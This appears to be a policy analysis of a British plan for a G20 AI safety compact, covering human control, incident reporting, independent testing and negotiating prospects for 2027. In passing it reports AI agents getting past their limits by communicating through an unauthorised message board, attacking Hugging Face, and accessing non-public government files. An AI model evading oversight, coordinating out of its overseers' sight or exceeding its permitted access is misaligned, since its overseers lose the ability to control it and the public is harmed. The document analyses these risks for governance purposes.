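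AISI drew on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. According to the Russian business publication Inc., the letter cites these figures:

- At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. AI made a substantial contribution to more than 90% of the company's research.
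- At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing agents whose daily work amounted to almost six eight-hour days. The figure at the start of the year was about half a day.
- In September OpenAI's agents would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, leaving out shares, if the company had paid its own public prices for them.

Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous model development. The OpenAI figures also measure how much work agents do, not how useful that work is. If a researcher runs ten versions of an experiment and throws nine away, all ten count toward the total.

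The directors identified a danger that does not depend on full automation. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to use other AI systems to do the checking. A fault that those systems miss could then affect the next generation of models. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some, so governments could learn late what the technology can do.

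AISI thinks progress could speed up considerably as early as 2027, but it does not claim to know when or by how much. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow development, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results without help. The directors also acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' own assessments. Developers may exaggerate their models' abilities to impress investors, although they also have reasons to play down anything that would invite regulation.

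AISI's own hacking tests provide some independent evidence. They found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 was doubling in under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. This supports the claim that capabilities are improving quickly, but is weaker evidence that AI can conduct original research. The letter's strongest point for the G20 is probably the lack of evidence that safety techniques will keep working, because it holds whether self-improvement arrives in 2027 or ten years later.

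### Human control

The first safeguard is that AI "does what we want", and people "can tell when it is going wrong and step in". A developer would have to train its systems to follow instructions, monitor what they do, and keep a reliable way to stop them. A company that left a thousand agents running experiments overnight would need a record of what each one did, alarms for suspicious behaviour such as contacting outside computers, and staff who could halt them all. Watching each agent separately might not be enough, because OpenAI's agents got past their limits in July by communicating through an unauthorised message board.

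A government would have to decide which developers the safeguard covers and employ people who can judge whether a company's controls work. It might also need the authority to halt a project, a power Burnham did not propose.

Stepping in is the easier part of this safeguard, because many G20 members already accepted a clause on overriding and shutting down AI systems when the OECD revised its principles in 2024. Making sure that AI "does what we want" is much harder. If AISI is right about current safety techniques, no developer can promise this for far more capable systems. Leaders could treat the phrase as a goal, which would change little, or as a condition for building such systems, which might stop some projects.

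It is also unclear how much human involvement counts as control. If another model wrote and checked a summary of 10,000 experiments and an engineer approved it, the engineer would formally be in charge but might have no realistic chance of noticing a fault. Burnham said humans must "always retain control", which could rule out that arrangement or merely require the engineer's signature.

### Transparency and incident reporting

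The second safeguard is for developers to be "open about what they know and quick to report incidents", so that governments and the public learn about the risks. A developer would have to publish its risk assessments and report when a system causes harm or escapes its limits. A developer that uses a powerful model internally for six months before release would arguably have to disclose the risks during those months too, since AISI is worried about that period.

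Each government would need an office to receive reports, staff to investigate them and rules on what to pass on to other countries. It would also have to keep some details secret for a while. If a model finds a weakness in software that hundreds of banks use, publishing the report before the banks have fixed it would help attackers.

Burnham has not defined an incident or said how quickly a company must report one. The British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, but it covers essential services such as health, energy and water, data centres, and companies that manage IT for others. If an AI agent escaped from a test and was caught before it did any damage, the escape might not count as an attack on any of them, even though other developers could learn a lot from it.

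American officials have already written down some of what a reporting system would need. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reported that in October the US standards institute (NIST) and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents during AI training and evaluation. They cover agents that act without instruction in ways that undermine their operator's controls. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, confirming that it has been contained before agents resume work, and notifying the government.

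This definition is narrower than Burnham's safeguard because it leaves out criminals who misuse a model after release. But it describes the July attack well, and the United States would find it harder to object to a definition that its own agencies wrote. However, the practices involve notifying a government, and sharing reports with 20 other G20 members would be a much bigger request.

### Independent verification

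Under the third safeguard, "independent experts can check developers are managing those risks". Developers would have to give outsiders access to their models, their safety tests and perhaps the staff who ran them. Governments would have to train or approve the experts and decide whose results to trust. A country without its own institute might rely on AISI, which is presumably one reason Burnham offered its help.

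AISI's own experience shows that such access can be fragile. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In September it said Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them.

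In October Narayan said AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, and that he was very confident it would be able to test the newest ones. He also said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. A promise in the compact would not by itself remove that dependence, because the American government could still tell companies to wait.

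The experts at least have some agreed methods to start from. In July 2026, the international network of testing bodies that grew out of the Seoul summit completed its first guidance on best practice, described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The network now calls itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name without the word "safety". China is still not a member, so a method agreed within the network would not settle who could examine a Chinese model.

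Burnham has also not said who counts as independent. A government institute may be independent of the company but not of its country's interests, and an auditor paid by the company may not want to lose a customer. He has not said what should happen after a bad result either. The safeguard as written covers only the checking, so if AISI found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could delay it, add protections or release it anyway.

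### Public benefit

The fourth safeguard is meant to let people trust that AI is "a force for good, not harm". Developers would build it to serve science and medicine, and would keep it away from "bad actors". To prevent misuse, they would have to block dangerous requests, watch for customers who get around the blocks and protect the model's files from theft. To serve science and medicine, they might have to give researchers cheap access, or choose some projects for their value to society over their likely profit.

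Governments have more to do under this safeguard than under the other three. They could pay for medical research, buy useful systems for hospitals and prosecute people who use AI for crime. But public confidence is an outcome that no developer or ministry can deliver by a set date. It is also a poor guide to safety, since people may trust a dangerous system or fear a harmless one.

The aim of keeping AI from bad actors could cause an argument about open-weight models, which criminals can download as easily as anyone else. Strictly applied, that aim would prevent the release of the most capable ones. China, India and Meta all have reasons to resist that, and Burnham has not said whether he intends it.

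The safeguard offers little to developing countries, which have mostly asked the G20 for computing power, data and training. A vaccine designed with AI would help people everywhere if they could get it, but a health ministry in a poorer country may still want to build or adapt its own tools. Burnham's offer of AISI's expertise is closer to what these governments asked for, though they would be trained to test models built by others.

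### The standards due before Miami

On 30 November Downing Street said AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the Miami summit. According to Inc., AISI planned drafts on monitoring of frontier models, transparency about automated research, and risk management.

A standard on monitoring might specify which of an agent's actions a company must record and how soon a person must look at an alarm. One on automated research might require companies to disclose how much of their research is done by AI and who checks that work, so that AISI would not have to rely on figures that companies choose to share. Developers now decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot confirm that they keep to their own limits. A common standard on risk management could at least make those limits comparable.

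The AI Security Institute (AISI) had begun this work in October. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress has outpaced several risk management practices, and that risks now appear earlier, while companies are still developing a model. AISI proposed to work with developers on best practice that "could later inform formal technical standards". Daws (2026), in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps*, treats the post as guidance on gaps in how companies train and evaluate models.

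AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. This may make companies more willing to help, and it suits an American administration that rejects global regulation. AISI also named its American counterpart at NIST as a partner. That body tests frontier models and helped to write the incident practices. American engineers who have worked on a standard might argue for it when their diplomats decide whether to accept it.

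But voluntary best practice falls short of the "new international standards" that Downing Street promised. A draft from one country's institute becomes an international standard only when other countries adopt it. AISI has the expertise to play the role that the Financial Stability Forum played in 2009, but it lacks an international membership.

The timing also makes the drafts unlikely to affect the Miami declaration, which was already at an advanced stage. They are more useful as preparation for 2027, since officials could comment on them for months before anyone asked a leader to sign.

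### An agreement abroad before a law at home

A British Cabinet committee is a group of ministers who can take decisions for the whole Cabinet. The new one is meant to make use of AI's opportunities while managing it safely. A G20 position on AI touches foreign policy, security, business and the budget, and a committee chaired by the prime minister can quickly settle disputes between the departments responsible. The committee also handles safety at a more senior level than in July, when the taskforce concentrated on growth and public services.

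The Budget backed the plan with another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. AISI will get only part of the money.

The UK government has not brought in a law making the four safeguards binding on developers in Britain. There are sensible reasons to seek an international agreement first. The companies that matter most are in the United States and China, and a developer that disliked a British law could delay releasing its products in Britain or not release them there at all. Rules that Parliament passed in 2027 might also differ from whatever the G20 agreed a few months later, in which case companies would have to adapt twice.

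The objection is that this order weakens the United Kingdom's standing. Burnham wants other governments to make developers report incidents and accept outside checks, but he does not require either at home. The European Union can point to its AI Act, which requires both. A negotiator from a reluctant country could reasonably ask why their government should promise something the British government has not done itself.

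The example of 2008 supports the objection more than Burnham suggested. G20 leaders agreed on principles first and left countries to implement them, but national supervisors already had legal power over banks. AISI has no comparable power over AI developers, so the United Kingdom would have to pass a law after the summit to enforce the compact. That would probably take until 2028 at the earliest, a year after the period in which AISI thinks progress could start to accelerate.

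Onwurah's question about statutory requirements shows that some MPs were uneasy about voluntary promises before Burnham announced his plan. ITPro reported that Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactic, wants the government to consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. Some pressure for legislation also comes from developers. In a November essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed principles for AI laws that included risk assessments, audits and independent evaluators, according to IBTimes UK.

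Human rights campaigners want a different kind of law and have called for a bill with mandatory duties and an independent regulator. In a September report on AI, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for protection against discrimination, protection of personal data and an effective remedy for people whom AI harms. The government's response was due by 14 November but had not appeared by 17 November. The compact would do little for someone who cannot rent a flat because software discriminates against Black applicants, since that software may be under full human control and pose no catastrophic risk.

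After three years of testing frontier models, the United Kingdom has knowledge that few governments can match. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the BBC in October that it was well placed to help lead work on safety guidelines. An incident-reporting law limited to the largest developers would not settle every doubt about British influence, but it would be fairly modest, and passing it before November 2027 would give British negotiators a working example to show their counterparts.

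### The Dumfries House Principles and a smaller coalition

King Charles has encouraged the discussion separately from the government. He convened a meeting on AI in the week before Burnham's UN speech, and Burnham mentioned it when he announced his plan for the G20. On 4 December the king launched the Dumfries House Principles, named after a historic house in Scotland.

They are an industry text, not a draft of the Manchester Compact. Governments did not negotiate them, so they do not commit any G20 member, and companies can support them without waiting for a summit. They could therefore serve as a trial of practices that governments might later adopt. But 16 developers already made voluntary promises in Seoul in 2024, and more promises will add little unless outsiders can check whether the companies keep them.

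Politico has written of a "coalition of the willing" on AI safety and reported doubts about the plan inside the British government. Such a coalition would let the United Kingdom go ahead with the members that agreed, as Japan did with the Osaka Track in 2019. The doubts could make the negotiations harder, because a government that expects London to lower its demands has a reason to wait. Preparing a smaller agreement in public carries a similar risk, since reluctant members would know that the summit could produce something without them.

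## To November 2027: which kinds of agreement are realistic

Leaders could leave Manchester with an AI agreement that changes almost nothing, or with one that requires developers to accept outside testing. The possible outcomes differ in how many governments must consent and how much each gives up. Some could occur together. For example, every member might reaffirm the 2019 principles while ten sign a stronger agreement.

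The table compares six outcomes for the summit of 27–28 November 2027. The likelihoods are the author's rough judgements as of early December 2026.

| Outcome | Whose consent it needs | Closest precedent | Main obstacle | Likelihood (author's estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaffirmation of existing principles | All members | New Delhi, 2023 | A dispute over trade or war that prevents any joint declaration | About 80% |
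| New safety principles | All members | G20 AI Principles, 2019 | US opposition to international rules | About 35% for a general text; about 10% for one with independent checks |
| Endorsement of technical standards | All members | Principles on bankers' pay, 2009 | No finished standard that China helped to write | About 10% to endorse standards; about 40% to welcome or note work on them |
| Mandate for a working group or standing body | The presidency, for a year; all members and later presidencies, for longer | The FSB, 2009 | US objections to new AI bodies | About 40% for a working group; about 5% for a standing body |
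| A text for willing members | Those who sign | Osaka Track, 2019 | Absence of the United States or China | About 70% |
| Binding rules | Each government, and often its parliament | None in the G20 | The G20 makes no law, and the United States is opposed | Below 1% |

### What every member might accept

Reaffirming the G20 AI Principles requires nothing new of a government. Ministers at Chapel Hill acknowledged them in both their joint statement and a text on AI skills, even though the host wanted fewer rules. In the skills text, they also acknowledged "the importance of international cooperation", according to the copy on the G20 Research Group's site.

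A plain reaffirmation would leave the G20 without a clause on shutting down AI systems. The United Kingdom could go a little further and ask leaders to reaffirm the principles as the OECD revised them in 2024. Many members have already accepted the revised text at the OECD, so the debate would mostly be with those that have not, such as China, India and Russia.

New safety principles would be much harder to agree. The Chapel Hill text committed governments to very little, yet Lutnick said that getting every country there to agree took an "enormous amount of work", according to Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech*. Trump will still be president when leaders meet in Manchester, and Rogers (2026), in *Britain's chairing of the G20 should start with the Commonwealth*, argues that his administration prefers deals that run through Washington and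 turns to tariffs when others refuse its demands.

A general text still has a reasonable chance. Trump has said he favours minimal safety mechanisms, Xi wants AI to stay under human control, and both governments signed the voluntary declaration in New Delhi. British officials could also borrow much of the wording from texts that one or both governments have already accepted.

### The four safeguards as a G20 draft

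Two texts are especially useful for drafting the compact. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments called for "increased transparency by private actors developing frontier AI capabilities" and for "tools for safety testing", as quoted in BusinessLIVE's *US, China and scores of governments sign AI safety 'Bletchley Declaration'* (2023). The G20 ministers' statement from Chapel Hill is less specific but more recent, and the current US administration wrote much of it. The table compares this wording with the safeguards that the Prime Minister's Office published. The author drafted the third column.

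| British safeguard | Wording members have accepted | A version all might accept | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People "can tell when it is going wrong and step in" | "Human oversight" as a matter to address (G20, 2023); a way to override or shut down systems (OECD, 2024) | People should be able to oversee AI systems and, as appropriate, override them or take them out of service. | The promise that AI "does what we want", and proof that the controls work |
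| Developers are "open about what they know and quick to report incidents" | "Increased transparency by private actors" (Bletchley, 2023) | We encourage developers of frontier AI to be transparent about risks and to share information on incidents voluntarily. | The speed of reporting, and any duty to report |
| "Independent experts can check developers are managing those risks" | "Tools for safety testing" (Bletchley, 2023); "measurement science for AI" (Chapel Hill, 2026) | We will advance measurement science for AI, including tools for safety testing. | Independence, and access to the models |
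| AI is "a force for good, not harm" | "Secure and trustworthy" AI (Chapel Hill, 2026); managing foreseeable misuse (G20, 2019) | We will promote secure and trustworthy AI for the benefit of our peoples and work to prevent its misuse. | Any limit on open-weight models |

The safeguard on public benefit could pass almost unchanged, because no government opposes good uses of AI. The safeguard on human control needs the words "as appropriate", which let each government decide when a shutdown mechanism is necessary. A developer could then tell its government that the mechanism was not appropriate for a model used only internally, the use that worries AISI most.

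Incident reporting would probably have to become voluntary. Even mandatory reports might come too late for some dangers. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone commits a crime or has an incident to report, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. He would have developers notify a regulator confidentially before release, which goes much further than a sentence that "encourages" reporting after an accident.

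Independent checks are the hardest to keep. The United States accepted outside testing only under Biden, and China has not said who should do the testing. Each country may also fear that a foreign tester would learn its companies' secrets.

As a compromise, each member could choose its own experts, independent of the developer, to check models. American experts would examine American models, and Chinese experts would examine Chinese ones. This would respect the "national sovereignty" that ministers insisted on at Chapel Hill. Other countries would have to trust the results, but developers would no longer be the only judges of their own work. Of the wording the United Kingdom might realistically win, this would probably do the most for safety.

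British negotiators can also present the compact as an application of the Carolina Principles. An AI system that designs its successor with little human involvement is a good candidate for the "novel considerations" on which G20 ministers wanted new regulation to focus. Negotiators can also use wording that companies helped supply in the Dumfries House Principles, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026): "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". Executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft attended the launch, so Washington would find it harder to dismiss the phrase as hostile to American business. But the phrase covers only who is responsible after harm happens, not whether anyone checks a model first.

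### Endorsing standards before they exist

The British government will first seek consensus in the G20 on technical standards for developing advanced AI, according to ENIKOS's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. This is a sensible place to start because engineers can often settle details that diplomats cannot. Ministers at Chapel Hill also accepted that standards, alongside competition, can help make models secure and trustworthy, and said they aimed to promote "outcome-oriented standards, including international standards".

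Leaders could endorse the principles on bankers' pay in 2009 because a recognised international body had already written them. In AI, the nearest equivalent is the best-practice guidance from the AI Security Institute and its partners in the testing network, but China would be endorsing a document written by a group it does not belong to.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) would be more neutral, because China takes part in it. But ISO usually needs about three years to produce a standard, so work started in January 2027 would finish around the end of 2029. AISI can have drafts ready sooner because it writes them itself, but for the same reason other governments may not regard them as international.

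Leaders are therefore more likely to welcome work on standards than to endorse a finished text. Biometric Update points out that standards can define trust but cannot enforce it. For instance, if a standard required a developer to log everything its agents do, someone would still need the power to demand the logs.

### Proposals for a G20 body on AI

In 2020, Thorsten Jelinek, Wendell Wallach and Danil Kerimi proposed a G20 coordinating committee for the governance of AI. They chose the G20 because it brings together the largest economies and their leaders. The committee would plan and coordinate how countries reduce the risks of AI and help the many existing groups work together, but it would not regulate anyone. Wallach had earlier developed the idea with the legal scholar Gary Marchant, and the two had compared such a committee to the conductor of an orchestra.

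The proposal has become more practical since 2020, when there was little to coordinate because no government had an institute for testing frontier models. A committee set up in 2027 could compare the network's testing methods with China's and find out which countries lacked the staff to use either. But it might become another meeting where officials describe what they are already doing, unless leaders gave it a specific task and a deadline.

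In 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, made a more ambitious proposal. They wanted a Geotechnology Stability Board, modelled on the FSB, in which national regulators and standards bodies would work together to contain disruption from AI. They also proposed a scientific panel to establish the facts, which the UN has since created, and a separate arrangement for the United States and China to limit the dangers of their competition.

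In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). Their model is FINRA, a private American body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. FINRA has power because American law requires most brokers to join and a government agency oversees it. Without a similar law, an AI company that disliked the authority's rules could leave. A G20 committee could still use those rules as a starting point if governments and outside experts could change them.

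The United States does not want new bodies to oversee AI, which is an obstacle to every plan for a permanent intergovernmental body. A body that coordinates governments is different from one that oversees companies, and the United States did join the testing network. But it has cut most of the G20's working groups and is unlikely to want a permanent new body.

The United Kingdom can create a temporary task force largely on its own authority, as South Africa did in 2025. SAIIA advises it to set up multi-year technical work, including on digital governance, that would be better protected from political changes between presidencies. This is a good aim, but a presidency cannot guarantee that the work will continue, because the next chair can decline to call the meetings.

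### How far the comparison with finance holds

Burnham's comparison with the financial crisis works for the method he has in mind, but less well for the conditions that allowed that method to succeed.

In 2009 national regulators already had power over banks, so they could apply an international principle. The European Union has a similar authority for frontier AI, but the United Kingdom does not, and many G20 members have no body that could test a frontier model. Leaders in Manchester could therefore agree on excellent principles that most governments have nobody to apply.

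The losses in 2009 were also visible. Banks had failed, governments had spent huge sums on rescues, and millions had lost their jobs. The AI incidents of 2026 caused much less damage. In September, for example, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on a health statistics website, and a review found that it had not reached sensitive personal data. Biometric Update reported that the UN's scientific panel called the attack on Hugging Face "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI. But finance ministers rarely respond as strongly to warnings as to financial losses.

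The most important difference between banking and AI is probably where the companies are based. When the FSB first listed the banks whose failure could endanger the whole financial system, in 2011, it named 29 banks from 12 countries. Many governments had such banks and wanted their neighbours to control theirs, so each could offer to control its own in return. Most developers of frontier models are in the United States and China, and nearly all the biggest AI companies are American, according to The Indian Express' *US urges G20 to adopt lighter AI regulation*. Most other members would be asking for controls on an industry they do not have.

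They do have some influence as customers. If banking supervisors in Britain, Canada and Japan asked banks to use only AI models that had passed an independent test, developers would have a commercial reason to take it. Smout and Piper report in *UK PM Burnham to highlight 'huge risks' of frontier AI* that Bailey, the FSB's chair, called in November for more international cooperation on testing new models. Supervisors could start with the models that banks buy, without a new G20 body. Such a requirement would not cover a model that a developer keeps for its own research.

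### Going ahead with willing members

The British government wants to use its presidency to build a regulatory coalition of the willing, The National reported. Snower thinks universal agreement on AI is unlikely and wants the G20 to make such coalitions a regular part of its work rather than treat them as second best. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that other middle powers, influential countries that are weaker than the United States or China, increasingly see the need to cooperate.

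A coalition could agree on things that the whole G20 would refuse. Chan and two co-authors, writing for the G7 summit at Évian in 2026, proposed that governments accept each other's tests of high-risk AI agents before deployment and set up a joint system for reporting incidents. If Japan had tested an AI agent that defends computer networks, Canada could use the results instead of repeating the tests. Governments would first need shared testing methods, and the three authors note that no agreed international standards exist for evaluating agents before deployment.

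Companies could join even if their governments stayed out. A coalition could ask the 16 companies that made promises in Seoul to let its institutes check whether they keep them. It could also make agreeing to these checks a condition of government contracts, which are worth a lot in countries with large public health systems.

The 70% estimate counts any text on AI safety that at least five members sign at or around the summit. That is an easy test to meet, because several members already work together in the testing network. Giving the text practical effect is harder. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the United Kingdom can lead on preventing a loss of control over AI, but needs the United States and China to take part. A coalition without the United States could test only the models that American companies chose to supply and their government allowed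 them to share.

The United Kingdom could also put the safety text in the main declaration and record which members do not accept it, as the United States did with China's dissent at the finance ministers' meeting in 2026. If only one member objected, this would give the compact more weight than a separate document would. If that member were the United States, the others would have a common position on record but American policy would not change, much as happened with climate at the Hamburg summit in 2017.

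Binding rules are out of reach for the G20 itself, but countries can still make their own. Fusco's comparison found binding duties in the EU's AI Act and in Californian law, alongside a voluntary federal process in the United States. Lawmakers might adopt a good G20 definition of an incident in such laws, as they did in Europe with the OECD's definition of an AI system. This influence is slow, and governments can ignore a definition they dislike.

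### The case for another forum

Supporters of the United Nations have a strong argument about fairness. Bangladesh has more than 170 million people and no seat in the G20, yet an AI-assisted attack that shut down hospitals could hit it as hard as any member. The host decides which outsiders attend G20 meetings, and the 2026 host also excluded a member. Every government can speak at the UN, which already has a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. The General Assembly is due to hold an informal plenary on responsible AI on 15 December 2026, the second day of the Miami summit, to build support for the dialogue in May 2027.

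The UN is better placed than the G20 to establish facts and hear from the countries most likely to be left out. It is less suited to negotiating what a few powerful companies must do, partly because the United States rejects its role in AI governance. Biometric Update describes a division of labour in which the UN coordinates, standards bodies write technical requirements, governments enforce them and independent evaluators check the results. G20 leaders could complement the UN's work by promising to follow agreed testing methods and asking the UN panel to report on the evidence.

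Others would leave the matter to the United States and China. If the two governments agreed on tests for the models their companies develop, one negotiation would cover most frontier models, while a G20 text signed by every member except those two would cover very few. Two governments can also discuss secret capabilities more freely than 21 members can, and these two have a direct interest in avoiding an accident that one of them mistakes for an attack.

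A bilateral agreement with verification would do more for safety than the compact, but the channel agreed in September 2026 does not include verification, and relations may get worse. The title of a Brookings briefing from the summer refers to a "widening US-China divide". Other countries would have no way to know whether the two were keeping their promises, or whether they had agreed to tolerate a risk that everyone else would bear. The United Kingdom should welcome any bilateral deal and try to copy its wording into the G20 text, since neither government could easily reject its own words.

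The best argument for the G7 is that its members have already agreed on a detailed code of conduct, and most of them have institutes that can test models. Allies can also share sensitive results more easily.

A small group is better for developing test methods, but the absence of China is a serious weakness when countries need to agree what everyone should do with the results, especially now that companies around the world download Chinese open-weight models. Moving the compact to the G7 in 2027 would also put the most sceptical member, as that year's chair, in charge of the negotiations.

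### Whether weak principles do harm

Some critics think principles without verification are worse than none. Voters hear that leaders have agreed to keep AI under control and assume someone is checking. A minister who wants a domestic law then has to explain why the international agreement is not enough. Developers can say they support the principles, and nobody can show otherwise. Chan and Alden call a similar danger "hollowness" and name it and fragmentation into competing systems as the two main risks for global AI governance.

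Weak wording can also last, and it might make stronger wording harder to agree on than if there were no text. Negotiators who cannot agree tend to fall back on old texts, as they did in Cape Town in 2025. If leaders accepted "voluntary" incident reporting in Manchester, a government opposing mandatory reporting in 2030 could cite that wording.

Supporters answer that many useful agreements began with little content. The OECD added a shutdown clause to its AI principles only in 2024, and the FSB grew out of a much weaker forum. Without an agreed text, officials have less reason to meet, and their budgets are easier to cut.

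The critics are right about some texts and wrong about others, often depending on what happens after a text is agreed. The OECD improved its principles because a committee had to review them after five years, but G20 leaders assigned nobody to review theirs. If Burnham cannot get independent checks in 2027, setting a fixed date to review the text would be more useful than adding another adjective to it. As chair, he could also publish a list of what members discussed but did not agree on, which would make it harder to claim that the matter was closed.

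### The 2027 calendar

The British government does not appear to have published its calendar of ministerial meetings by 4 December 2026. These are the main fixed or expected dates for AI:

- Before 14 December 2026: AISI is due to publish draft standards for discussion.
- 14–15 December 2026: leaders meet in Miami, where Burnham plans to outline his ideas. The United Kingdom then takes over the G20.
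- 2027, date to be confirmed: Switzerland is due to host the next summit in the series that began at Bletchley.
- May 2027: the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance meets in New York.
- Mid-2027: the United States is due to host the G7 summit.
- 27–28 November 2027: G20 leaders meet in Manchester.

The compact needs to advance quickly to fit this timetable. The OECD's experts first met in September 2018, and G20 ministers accepted the resulting principles nine months later. If work on the compact began in December 2026 and moved at the same pace, ministers could have a text by September 2027, leaving the sherpas about two months. The earlier process was easier because the OECD's members mostly agreed and the experts did not have to negotiate with China. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that Burnham wants international work to begin immediately.

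The troika in 2027 will consist of the United States, the United Kingdom and South Korea, which is due to chair in 2028. The American seat gives Washington an early look at British plans and a chance to weaken them before other members see a draft. South Korea is a more promising partner because it co-hosted the Seoul summit and hosted the testing network's meeting in July 2026. If it promised in 2027 to continue a working group on AI safety, members would have good reason to send the group their best officials. The United Kingdom should ask for that promise early, while South Korea is still planning its priorities.

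### What could change the odds

A serious incident could change the negotiations more than any draft. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. It blames the deadlock on the politics and economics of AI rather than a lack of foresight. The United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, while middle powers struggle to catch up. The paper advises governments and companies to prepare now for what they would do after a crisis.

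Events in the summer of 2026 suggest that a minor crisis is not enough to get loss of control over AI into a G20 text. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and the text that G20 ministers adopted seven weeks later did not mention loss of control. An incident that closed hospitals or froze payments in several countries would be harder to leave out.

The cause of an AI incident would matter as much as its size. If an AI system escaped from a test and caused great damage that no government intended, every member could present itself as a potential victim, and agreement on human control and incident reporting would become much more likely. If hackers working for one member used AI to attack another, the victim would want sanctions and the accused would deny responsibility. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that the country should prepare for an AI-powered attack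 on critical infrastructure within two years, and that China was probably the best equipped to carry one out, Smout and Piper reported. Such an attack just before the Manchester summit could prevent China and the United Kingdom from agreeing on any text.

American policy towards its allies could lead them to cooperate more closely. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. A longer interruption would give middle powers a stronger reason to want guaranteed access for testing, and perhaps to build their own models.

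The result in Miami will matter sooner. If leaders endorse the Carolina Principles, the United Kingdom will have to make its safeguards compatible with them. If the summit ends without a declaration, the principles will have less authority, and it will be harder to argue that G20 leaders can agree on anything. A British law on incident reporting would help in either case, because other governments could judge the proposal by how the law worked in practice.
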